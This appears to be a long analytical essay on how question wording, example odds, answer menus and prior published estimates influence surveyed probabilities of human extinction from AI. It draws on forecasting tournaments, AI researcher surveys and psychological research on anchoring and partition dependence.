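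Karger expects examples to help. People get little practice with one-in-a-million chances in daily life, and Karger thinks they often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. A 5% chance of extinction by 2100 is 15,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Someone who had never made that comparison might well be startled and want to revise their answer. The institute's later study of accuracy weakly supports this view, since members of the public who made better short-range forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the chance of extinction.

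Removing the last few entries from the list made a big difference to some people's answers, which suggests that the list did more than teach people how to use small numbers. A person who believes the chance is 1 in 15 million can write 15,000,000 whether or not the page mentions presidents.

The low median also looks implausible. A chance of 1 in 15 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is roughly 1 in 1.2 billion per year. If that rate stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. Mammal species typically last about a million, which would imply a chance nearer to 1 in 13,000 over 78 years, not counting nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk may be much lower. Even so, a person would need unusual confidence in human survival to reach the survey's figure by reasoning, and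 it is doubtful that half of the respondents had it.

The choice of examples could have encouraged such low estimates, even if the odds listed were accurate. Death by lightning and becoming president happen to individuals at a known rate, and next to them human extinction may look like another freak event. A list that included the chance of a great-power war in a given century would invite comparison with a large-scale catastrophe instead.

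Many respondents may also have no particular number in mind. They may simply believe that extinction is very unlikely and use whatever the question offers to express this. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, whom *New York Times* journalists asked on a podcast about the probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards the lower end. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was not zero, maybe 15%. She may have thought 15% was low compared with other people's estimates, or she may have chosen the number to sound reassuring.

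This last reading fits the results best. It explains why answers to both questions fell by a similar factor, why the median for AI stayed at about half of the median for all causes, and why some people moved to the new end of the list when the old end was removed. It does not exclude the other readings, because a person with only a vague initial belief needs an anchor more and may also learn more from an example.

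Asking about decisions as well as probabilities would help to distinguish these readings. Karger wonders whether people's beliefs about what to do vary with the wording as much as their numbers do. If respondents who had just said "1 in 30 million" supported the same safety rules for AI as those who had said "2%", their views about AI would be much the same, and the 600,000-fold gap would come from how they turn those views into numbers. If support for the rules fell sharply along with the estimate, the examples would have changed what people believed, whether or not the new beliefs were more accurate.

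### Whether experts would move as far

People arguing about AI policy often cite the estimates of experts and superforecasters, but rarely the public's. Karger notes that the public gave roughly the same numbers as those two groups before the examples lowered its estimates, and thinks this should make anyone who takes 0.3% or 3% at face value more cautious. When the interview appeared in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the examples on experts or superforecasters.

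A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, said that the team had thought a lot about framing while designing the tournament but had not spent much time on this effect, and that its size had surprised them. The employee still expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants. The employee thought the question would influence most of the experts less because they had already formed considered views about the risks, and that superforecasters should be less likely to treat odds and percentages differently because they are more fluent with probabilities than the public.

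Titotal agreed with the prediction but did not find it reassuring, because an effect smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be enormous. They imagined superforecasters' estimates falling by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. Those drops would take the tournament's median estimates for extinction by AI from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters, and from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 for experts. Both groups would then put the risk at about the lifetime risk of death by lightning, and the experts would be slightly less worried than the superforecasters. Titotal also doubted that every expert already had an estimate. People in the effective altruism movement, where such estimates are a common topic, may have one, but an AI researcher from outside it may be considering the question for the first time.

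There is indirect evidence on both sides. Superforecasters seem to benefit from using precise numbers. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes research on geopolitical forecasts by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and others, who found that forecasts became less accurate when people had to use words or a scale with too few categories. According to Mellers, this discarded information from the most accurate forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. In the tournament, some superforecasters gave AI extinction probabilities far below one in a million without a list of examples to prompt them, so answering in percentages did not keep everyone above 1%.

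However, rare events in geopolitics are still much more common than 1 in 15 million. Forecasters learn from feedback, and a person who practises with whole percentages gets no feedback on whether they can tell 0.004% from 0.008%. That feedback would also be hard to get, because a researcher would need around a million of someone's "one in a million" forecasts to check whether they are right.

Even AI researchers, answering questions about their own field, give different answers depending on the format. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found, as an earlier survey had, that they expect advanced AI later when asked about fixed years than when asked about fixed probabilities. The earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports that the choice of framing affected the answers to all of its prediction questions, as well as those in pilot studies, although the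 two framings are logically equivalent apart from asking about different points on the same curve. The earlier survey averaged the two sets of answers.

That result concerns dates, so we can't use it to estimate how far experts' estimates of extinction would fall if the experts saw a list of everyday odds. But it suggests their estimates would probably move at least a little.

### Testing the question on risks with known odds

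Researchers can't check an estimate of extinction risk, but they can test whether a way of asking produces good answers about other improbable events. In September 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute listed finding and validating better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts among five topics for future research. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, leads a large experiment on the subject. Karger says the researchers ask people how likely someone is to die from lightning, a falling fridge or some other cause with a known death rate, and vary the form of the question. They can then measure each person's error against the true rate without waiting for something to happen.

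In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but did not say which ones. The team had forecasts from only a few hundred people at that point, and Karger did not know whether the pattern would hold. It was also unclear whether people do better when they think hard about such a question or when they answer without much thought.

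Karger tried the idea out on Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, by asking for the chance that a person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that allergies to stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and the second by a factor of about 1.4.

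In this case the example raised the estimate, and Rodriguez went well past the number given, which looks more like learning than anchoring. Karger stresses that this is a single anecdote. The example was also unusually helpful, because deaths from lightning and deaths from stings are similar enough to compare, and Rodriguez knew something about allergies that was relevant to which was more common. Few people know anything comparable about whether extinction by AI is more likely than a newborn becoming president.

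Experiments of this kind also need to include events that are not especially rare. If every true answer is below 1 in 10,000, any method that pushes estimates down will appear to improve them, even if it would also push estimates of a true 5% probability down to 1 in a million. Atanasov's experiment covers middling probabilities as well as low ones, so it should reveal whether a method merely lowers people's answers. This is essential if the results are to guide questions about extinction, because people disagree about whether that probability is tiny or middling.

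Rodriguez asked whether lessons from lightning would carry over to risks that have no known rate. Karger thinks they might, in part, because most people who haven't looked it up know about as little about the chance of death by lightning as about the chance of extinction, so both questions test how people put a vague belief into numbers. But anyone can look up the death rate from lightning, whereas there is no such rate for AI-caused extinction. Karger proposes to approach the harder question in stages, for example by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years' time, when technology may have changed the rate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, acknowledge that rare or unprecedented events are hard to foresee, even for highly skilled forecasters. A better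 question format could help people state their beliefs about such events accurately, but it would not give them more evidence.

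## Answer menus: what the choices on offer suggest

Respondents who pick a probability from a list see numbers before they answer, as the public did when shown the odds of dying from lightning. Even if the surveyor means the list only as a convenience, respondents can take it as a hint about which answers are normal.

### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

Two surveys published in 2021 raised this question because they asked similar people similar questions and got very different answers. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. Respondents could type any probability. They gave a median probability of 20% that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been, and 30% that AI systems not doing what their deployers intended would have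 the same result. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in August 2020, who gave a median probability of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had people choose from 33 values instead of writing their own number. The values ran from 0.0001% to 100%, with 14 below 10% and only two (95% and 100%) above 90%. In an online discussion of the results, Bensinger argued that so many finely spaced low values would lead respondents to think low answers were normal. Bensinger also noticed that the low values came first, and that people had to scroll down three screens to reach 65% or 80%. This order might have anchored people on 0.0001%, but Bensinger leaned towards thinking it had not mattered much. Laboratory research supports this doubt, since large replications have found little or no effect from numbers that people merely see.

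The list was also less precise for pessimists than for optimists. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a million could say so, but someone who thought it was 99% had to choose between 95% and complete certainty. One of Bensinger's respondents, who answered 98% and 96%, would have faced this choice.

Bensinger's argument might explain the gap between the surveys, but the questions differed in substance as well as format. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted deliberate misuse of AI and wars made worse by AI, while Bensinger's question about deployers' intentions covered neither. The broader question should have received higher answers, which makes the gap more puzzling. But a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might still be wonderful, and one respondent reported compromising between that reading and a disastrous one. "Existential catastrophe" sounds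 worse, and some people may have taken it to mean extinction.

The samples also differed. Both surveys went to MIRI and three other organisations, but only Bensinger approached people at OpenAI and DeepMind, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett approached a longer list of smaller groups. MIRI staff, who are unusually pessimistic, made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. In Bensinger's survey, their median answer to the question about deployers' intentions was 70%. Excluding them and the people who named no employer leaves only 22 people, with a median of 26% and a mean of about 28%. That mean is close to the other survey's 23%, but the medians are still well apart.

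One of the people who ran the survey with the list attributed the gap to wording, chance, the number of MIRI staff and Bensinger's own influence. Some of Bensinger's respondents had followed a forum debate in which Bensinger predicted high answers, and probably most knew that Bensinger considered the risk high. This may have raised answers to the open survey, whether or not the list lowered answers to the other one. Open questions do not always produce high numbers. AI researchers who take the ESPAI also write in their own percentages, and their median is 5%.

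Open answers also have practical drawbacks. Two of Bensinger's respondents wrote numbers such as "80" and "15" where others wrote decimals, and Bensinger had to assume they meant percentages. Another gave intervals, including one from 10% to 90%, and Bensinger left that person off the chart.

### What people read into a scale

Schwarz (1990), in *Response alternatives*, argues that a list of choices can distort answers even when it includes the one a respondent wants to give. In a survey interview, as in a conversation, people have to work out what the question means, recall what they know and form an answer before they report it. The choices on offer can influence them at any of these stages.

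Schwarz and three co-authors tested this in *Response scales* (1985), in experiments with 132 adults and 79 employees. They asked people how much television they watched each day. One scale started with "up to 30 minutes", and the other was shifted towards longer times. People given the second scale reported watching more. Few people keep count of the hours they watch, so they have to estimate. According to Schwarz and colleagues (1991), respondents assume that the middle of the scale represents average behaviour and that its ends represent the extremes. A person who feels like an average viewer will therefore choose something near the middle, whatever number is there.

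If AI researchers did the same with the 33 values, someone who felt about as worried as the average colleague would choose the 17th, which is 20%. On a list with evenly spaced values, the same person would choose 50%. The actual median was 10%, two places below the middle of the list. This is consistent with people having used the list as a guide, but equally consistent with half of them believing the risk was 10% or less.

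Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, gives a more exact account of how people judge an item against a set of others. On this theory, a judgement is a compromise between the item's position in the range, R, and its rank among the other items, F:

judgement = w × R + (1 − w) × F

Here w is the weight that a person gives to the range. Parducci's theory concerned ratings of things such as size, so applying it to a list of probabilities goes somewhat beyond its original use. On the list of 33 values, 10% is a tenth of the way from the lowest value to the highest, but 14 of the other 32 values are smaller, which puts it 44% of the way up by rank. With equal weights on range and rank, 10% would feel about 27% of the way up. On a list running from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, it would feel 10% of the way up. Someone who wanted to express "fairly low"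 might therefore choose 10% on the evenly spaced list but look for a smaller value on the 33-value list.

Numbers can also change how people understand the words beside them. In an experiment that Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues describe in *Rating Scales*, German adults rated their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5. When the points ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose a value from −5 to 0, although these were the same positions on the scale. Respondents may have taken 0 out of 10 to mean an absence of success, and −5 to mean outright failure.

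### A test with psychiatric patients

Researchers have tested Bensinger's idea quite closely in mental health law, using probabilities rather than television viewing or success in life. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, asked 191 people, mostly students, to read descriptions of 32 imaginary patients with mental illness. For each patient, participants estimated the probability that the patient would harm someone within three years, and said whether the patient was dangerous and whether the authorities should use coercion if the patient refused treatment.

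About half the participants used a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The others used a scale with many more small values, including 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and its highest option was "greater than 40%". Slovic and Monahan then gave eight of the descriptions to 137 mental health professionals who did forensic work and had practised for an average of 12 years.

| Group and judgement | Scale in steps of 10% | Scale with more small values |
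|---|---|---|
| Mostly students: mean probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Mostly students: answers of 10% or less | 10.8% | 67.7% |
| Mostly students: "dangerous" | 37.0% | 30.5% |
| Mostly students: "use coercion" | 48.6% | 40.4% |
| Professionals: mean probability of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Professionals: answers of 10% or less | 20.0% | 49.3% |
| Professionals: "dangerous" | about 33% | about 33% |
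| Professionals: "use coercion" | about 35% | about 35% |

In log-odds, the difference in mean probability was about 1.75 for the students and 1.09 for the professionals. The 10% median in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett differed from Bensinger's two medians by 0.81 and 1.35. An effect as large as the one among the professionals could therefore account for all of the smaller gap and most of the larger one, even if the two groups of researchers held the same opinions. That effect is still much smaller than the shift of 13.3 in the public's estimates of extinction from AI.

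The two scales differed at both ends, so some of the effect may have come from the missing high values and not from the additional low ones. To calculate the means, Slovic and Monahan had to assign a number to "greater than 40%", and chose 70%. But people using that scale could still give a high answer, and only 2.6% of their answers were "greater than 40%". Among the students who used steps of 10, 48% of answers were 50% or higher. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett kept the high values on their list, so any effect in their survey was probably weaker. Slovic and Monahan also do not say whether they assigned the scales at random, though it seems unlikely that a difference between the groups was large enough to explain the results.

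Participants largely agreed about which patients were riskier, whichever scale they used. Across patients, the correlation between the mean probabilities on the two scales was 0.95 for the students and 0.99 for the professionals. Slovic and Monahan conclude that people treated the probabilities as positions on a rating scale, with no meaning beyond their order. Among students with a clear cut-off for calling a patient dangerous, the median cut-off was 60% on one scale and 20% on the other, each about three-fifths of the way up its scale.

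As a result, the same number meant different things on different scales. When professionals working in steps of 10 gave a patient a 20% chance of harming someone, they called that patient dangerous 2% of the time, compared with 53% on the other scale. Anyone who compares 20% estimates of AI catastrophe from two surveys without checking the answer menus could wrongly assume that they mean the same thing.

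These results also bear on Ezra Karger's question of whether wording changes people's views on what to do as much as it changes their probability estimates. The professionals' estimates fell by more than half, but their judgements about danger and coercion hardly changed. The students' judgements changed more, but still far less than their estimates. At least for people with relevant experience, the scale seems to have affected how they expressed a belief more than the belief itself.

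Training does not seem to solve the problem. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent summaries of real cases to forensic psychiatrists and psychologists and received 409 completed questionnaires. Respondents whose scale had more small values again gave lower probabilities. Teaching them how to make such judgements did not remove the effect, and neither did asking how many patients out of a group would be violent.

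The result may be different for AI, for two reasons. Participants in the 1994 experiments had 8 or 32 patients to tell apart and may have spread their answers over the scale to do so, which a respondent with a single question about catastrophe has no need to do. Some AI safety researchers also have a settled number that they would look for on any list. But nobody has experience of human extinction, whereas the forensic professionals had a good deal of relevant experience.

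### Dividing probability among outcomes

Other menus list possible events instead of probabilities, and respondents divide 100% among them. The ESPAI, for example, has asked AI researchers to do this with five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. How the surveyor divides up the possibilities can influence the answers, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

Fox and Clemen describe the effect in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving each of the n listed events a probability of 1/n, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. This resembles anchoring, except that the anchor comes from the number of categories instead of a stated figure. Fox and Clemen found the effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also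 showed it.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* presents a model in which a judgement is a weighted mixture of a person's support for an event and an equal split. In a simple version, where w is the weight on the equal split:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n

Suppose a researcher believes that the worst of five outcomes has a 1% chance, and gives a weight of one-tenth to the equal split. The answer will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. With the same weight, other beliefs and numbers of outcomes would give these answers:

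| Belief | Stated, two outcomes | Stated, five outcomes | Stated, ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% | 46% |

Even a small weight has a big effect on very low probabilities. With five outcomes, someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 gives an answer 200 times too high, while someone who believes it is 20% reports it exactly. Nobody with this weight could answer below 2%, however safe they thought AI was.

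The weight of one-tenth is only an illustration, and the weight must differ from person to person. A respondent who gives one of five outcomes a probability of 0.1% can't be putting more than 0.5% weight on the equal split. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that anchoring persisted even with careful questionnaire design, and proposed using statistical models to suggest corrections. In the example, subtracting 2 percentage points from the stated 2.9% and dividing by 0.9 recovers the original 1%. But the same correction would turn the 0.1% answer into a negative probability, so analysts can't use one weight to correct everyone's answers.

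Wording can have the same effect without a list. In 2003, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week. This suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and so an equal split of 1/2. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and an equal split of 1/7. People gave higher probabilities when the wording suggested only two possibilities. This also happened when they had some evidence to go on. After reading part of a job applicant's recommendation letter, people gave a median chance of success of 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested many.

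Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans. They found support for the effect in most probability questions, though it was weaker than in the original studies, but no consistent support for one item or for the claim that the wording changes which bets people choose. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* lists it as mixed. If the effect carries over to AI, asking whether AI will cause human extinction would tend to produce higher answers than asking people to choose among ten possible fates for humanity.

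The answer choices may have influenced estimates in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios, with a sixth category for anything else. An equal split would give each category 16.7%. The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for the five named scenarios and 20% for the sixth category. Three of the named scenarios involved misaligned AI systems gaining control of the future, and the median total for these three was 50%, the same as in an equal split.

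If the survey had combined these three scenarios into one, there would have been four categories, and an equal split would have given misaligned AI only 25%. Unsure respondents might then have given it less than 50%, and respondents' median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took the similarity of the estimates as a reason to study the neglected scenarios more closely, but some of that similarity may have come from how they divided up the possibilities.

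However, most respondents don't seem to have simply split the probability equally among the scenarios. 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The medians look similar partly because people with strong but opposite views balanced each other out.

### Seven ranges at Harvard

Kestin and Soares combined numbers with words in the answer menu for their survey at Harvard. They ran the survey in March 2026 at a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. For the next 35 minutes, Kestin raised counterarguments and common questions in a moderated conversation, and then the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards. Kestin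 and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

They chose ranges to make the survey easier for a general audience. To calculate averages, they replaced each range with its midpoint.

| Range | Label | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | roughly a coin flip | 50% |
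| 60–80% | more likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | near certain | 97.5% |

The mean rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% afterwards. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range and six to a lower one. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

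Before the talk, the mean answer was 50.5%, the median fell in the 40–60% range, and 57% of people chose a range starting at 40% or higher. Random choice among the ranges would give almost the same results, with a mean of 50%, a median in the same range and the same 57% share. But the audience can't have been choosing at random each time, because 61% gave the same answer an hour later, and random choice would produce a match only about 14% of the time. A more plausible worry is that people with a vague sense of danger used the middle of the menu as their starting point. Before the talk, only 17% said they were very or completely confident in their answer.

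The labels may also have shifted the answers of people who think about risk in words. Many sceptics would call human extinction by AI "possible but unlikely", even if they put the chance at 1 in 1,000. That phrase is the label for 20–40%, while the range that includes 1 in 1,000 is labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Some sceptics may have avoided that range because they did not consider extinction impossible.

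The single range for everything under 5% can also hide changes of mind. Kestin and Soares recorded every answer in it as 2.5%, which is 750,000 times the public's median of 1 in 30 million. They would have recorded no change for someone whom the talk moved from 4% to 1 in 30 million (a shift of 14 in log-odds), but a 20-point rise for someone who went from 59% to 61%.

The reported rise in the median from 50% to 70% is similarly imprecise, because these figures are the midpoints of ranges. The true median could have risen by a point or two, from just under 60% to just over it, or by almost 40 points. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the ranges limit what they can detect. They gave everyone the same menu, so their results can't show how much it affected the answers.

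To measure that effect, a surveyor could ask three randomly chosen groups the same question about AI catastrophe. One group would write in a number, another would choose from the list of 33 values, and the third would choose from its mirror image, which has 14 values above 90% and two below 10%. If Bensinger is right, the mirror image should produce the highest answers. Showing the values in descending order to half of each list group would test Bensinger's doubt about their order.

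## Earlier forecasts and earlier answers: the 2022 forecasting tournament

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave participants a list of earlier estimates with the question about extinction from AI. Unlike lightning odds, an estimate from someone who has spent months on the question might contain information about AI, and a sensible respondent may want to take it into account. That makes it hard to tell whether a published forecast informed people or merely pulled their answers towards it.

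The tournament's 169 forecasters worked through four stages between June and October 2022. In the first, they each made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, and teammates voted on who should win cash prizes for the most useful explanations.

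In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger gave the median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 from the first stage and the end of the tournament.

| | First, private forecasts | Final forecasts | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −0.72 |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.28 |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 | |

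The gap halved in percentage points but shrank by only about 18% in log-odds. Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and news about AI safety may have reassured the experts during those months. Many experts also left early. A commenter beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Unless the experts' earlier and later medians cover the same people, the median could have fallen because the more worried experts left.

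### Seven earlier estimates

The documentation for the AI question included the list of earlier estimates. Titotal, who also wrote about the public survey, gave the numbers in a comment on a post by Hadshar and the institute: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The first stage hid other participants' forecasts but not published ones, so forecasters could probably read the list before even their private answers. If so, the tournament has no medians from people who had not seen the list.

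Titotal noticed that four of the seven estimates were identical and doubted that the experts' median had ended up near the same number by chance. In Titotal's account, experts were subconsciously afraid to stray far from 5%, while superforecasters were better at resisting this influence and at noticing that most of the estimates came from the effective altruism movement and might share a bias. The argument depends on this difference between the groups, because both saw the list, and the list alone can't explain why their first medians differed by a factor of 12.

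One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected a different effect. They thought many people had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%, and a similar one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as the "doomer" opinion and had not wanted to look even crazier by going above it. In that case, the list would have lowered only the pessimists' forecasts.

If titotal is right, many experts would have given lower answers without the list, but if the participant is right, some would have given higher ones.

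Some forecasters also had a good reason to stay below 10%. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, which includes permanent disasters that people survive. The tournament asked about AI killing everyone, or all but 5,000 people, by 2100, so someone who agreed with Ord should have given a lower number. Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar lists as 5%, covered existential catastrophe by 2070. Compared with the tournament's question, the broader outcome makes the probability higher and the earlier date makes it lower.

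The experts' individual answers don't fit either account very well. Apart from two very low outliers, the 29 final answers were spread fairly evenly across orders of magnitude, from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The median was about 3%, the midpoint of that spread. So the median was near 5% even though most answers were not, and too many answers were above 10% for it to have been a firm ceiling. A weaker pull on some answers remains possible. The experts' median also moved from slightly above 5% to clearly below it during the tournament, although the list was available throughout.

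### Similar people and borrowed arguments

Another commenter replied to titotal that the two sets of numbers may be similar because similar people produced them. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If many of the experts came from the same circles as the people on the list, their answers would have been similar even if no expert had read the list. Titotal had also raised this possibility, alongside anchoring.

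The same commenter recalled that forecasts had changed little during the tournament. That counts against the list having gradually influenced people over months of discussion. But the list could still have affected their first answers, and any such effect would have lasted because few people changed their minds.

Some forecasters openly deferred to published estimates. Karger remembers an expert who wrote that they were basing their forecast on Ord's book. A superforecaster objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two made no progress. Knowingly adopting an estimate and naming its source is taking advice, which differs from classic anchoring, in which people don't think the number has influenced them.

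The commenter who replied to titotal estimated that about an eighth of their group had used the structure of Carlsmith's forecast with their own numbers. Carlsmith had broken the risk into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. The first four were 65% that people could build a certain kind of powerful AI system, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 65% that some systems would seek power in very damaging ways. Their product is about 14%, and the last two steps reduce it to 5%.

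The commenter speculated that this method tends to produce estimates around 5% because people who can't picture a step clearly give it a probability too close to 50%. Six steps at 50% give 1.6%, six at 60% give 4.7%, and six at 70% give 12%. A forecaster would have to put every step at about 15% to reach 1 in 100,000. So two people could choose all their own probabilities and still end up near Carlsmith's answer because they had copied the number of steps. A control group that saw the structure but not Carlsmith's percentages would show how much of the resemblance came from the structure.

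### Taking advice and being anchored

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and let them revise. They measure how far people move with a fraction called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it. In many experiments the average weight is around 0.3. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that this average hides very different habits, because people often keep their own answer or switch entirely to the other person's instead of combining the two. When both people are about equally accurate, combining their answers usually gives a better estimate, so researchers have mostly worried that people take too little advice.

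Applying the formula to the tournament's medians gives a rough measure of how each group responded to the other. The experts moved 55% of the way towards the superforecasters' first median in percentage points, or 29% in log-odds. The superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers are now known. Nobody knows whether this also holds for forecasts to 2100. If it does, both groups gave the other's view too little weight, especially the superforecasters.

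Other people's forecasts don't always work as strong anchors. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, discussing and talking on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, and the typical concerned participant 31. According to Karger, the sceptics initially put the risk at about 0.1% and the concerned group at about 25%, and they converged very little. But the institute had chosen people who strongly disagreed, so they were probably much harder to influence than an AI researcher considering the question for the first time.

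An estimate can also act as both advice and an anchor. In *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (2017), Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told participants that the advice they were about to see was useless. Participants still moved towards it, even after the researchers accounted for deliberate use. This shift did not depend on the quality of the advice. If forecasters respond the same way, someone who reads Ord's estimate may give it the weight it deserves and then move a little further towards it without meaning to.

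Repeated estimates make it harder to decide how much weight a list deserves. Suppose a forecaster's own view is 0.5%, and they average log-odds, giving each adviser's opinion the same weight as their own. They arrive at 1.6% if they count the four estimates of 5% as one opinion, and 3.2% if they count them as four independent opinions. Neither answer involves anchoring. Which is more reasonable depends on how much the four estimates shared data, arguments and people, as titotal suspected they did.

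An experiment could separate the effects of advice and anchoring by randomly assigning forecasters to different background material. Including a group with no list would show the list's total effect but not its cause, since both advice and anchoring should bring answers closer to 5%. The other groups would have to see lists that differ in how credible they are.

| Background material | If forecasters only take advice | If the numbers also anchor them |
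|---|---|---|
| No list | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| The original seven estimates | Answers move towards 5% | Answers move towards 5%, probably further |
| The same list, with a note that many of the estimates share sources | A smaller move | A smaller move, but some extra pull remains |
| A different list of real, lower estimates | Answers move down | Answers move down, probably further |
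| Numbers that the organisers describe as arbitrary | No move | Answers still move |

The organisers could take the lower estimates from Hadshar's table, which includes 1.9% by 2100 from the forecasting website Metaculus and 0.0005% by 2120 from a writer named Fodor. Comparing the third group with the second would be especially informative, because people who weigh evidence should care where the numbers came from.

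The more than five million words of written reasons collected in the tournament would also help. An analyst could check whether people who cited Ord or Carlsmith gave answers closer to theirs than people who didn't. But those who cited them may have already agreed with them, and people who were anchored without noticing would have cited nobody. The analyst could use the reasons to identify deliberate deference, but would need random assignment to measure anchoring that people didn't notice.

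### Predicting the other forecasters

The tournament's payment rules gave people another reason to study published estimates. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, so for long-range questions the institute asked people for their own belief, without payment, and then paid them for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say. Earlier expert estimates are an obvious guide to what experts will say. People gave their own belief first, so predicting the others' answers could not have influenced their first answer, but it might have influenced their revisions.

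There is little sign that this drew people towards the list. The five AI experts who were in the top fifth at predicting other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Five people are too few to show much, and predicting the forecasts well depended partly on realising how low the superforecasters' answers would be.

Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. They may have anchored on their own high forecasts when guessing other people's and adjusted too little. Or they may have talked mostly to people who agreed with them, which would produce the same error without anchoring.

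### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Forecasting websites face the same problem because they usually display the average forecast so far. Metaculus hides that figure for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones.

Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested the value of hiding other people's forecasts on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including others' forecasts, made more accurate forecasts but relied less on what they alone knew, which made the crowd's combined forecast less accurate. An experiment that restricted this information for randomly selected stocks and users confirmed that independent forecasts produced a better consensus. Estimize later began to hide other people's forecasts.

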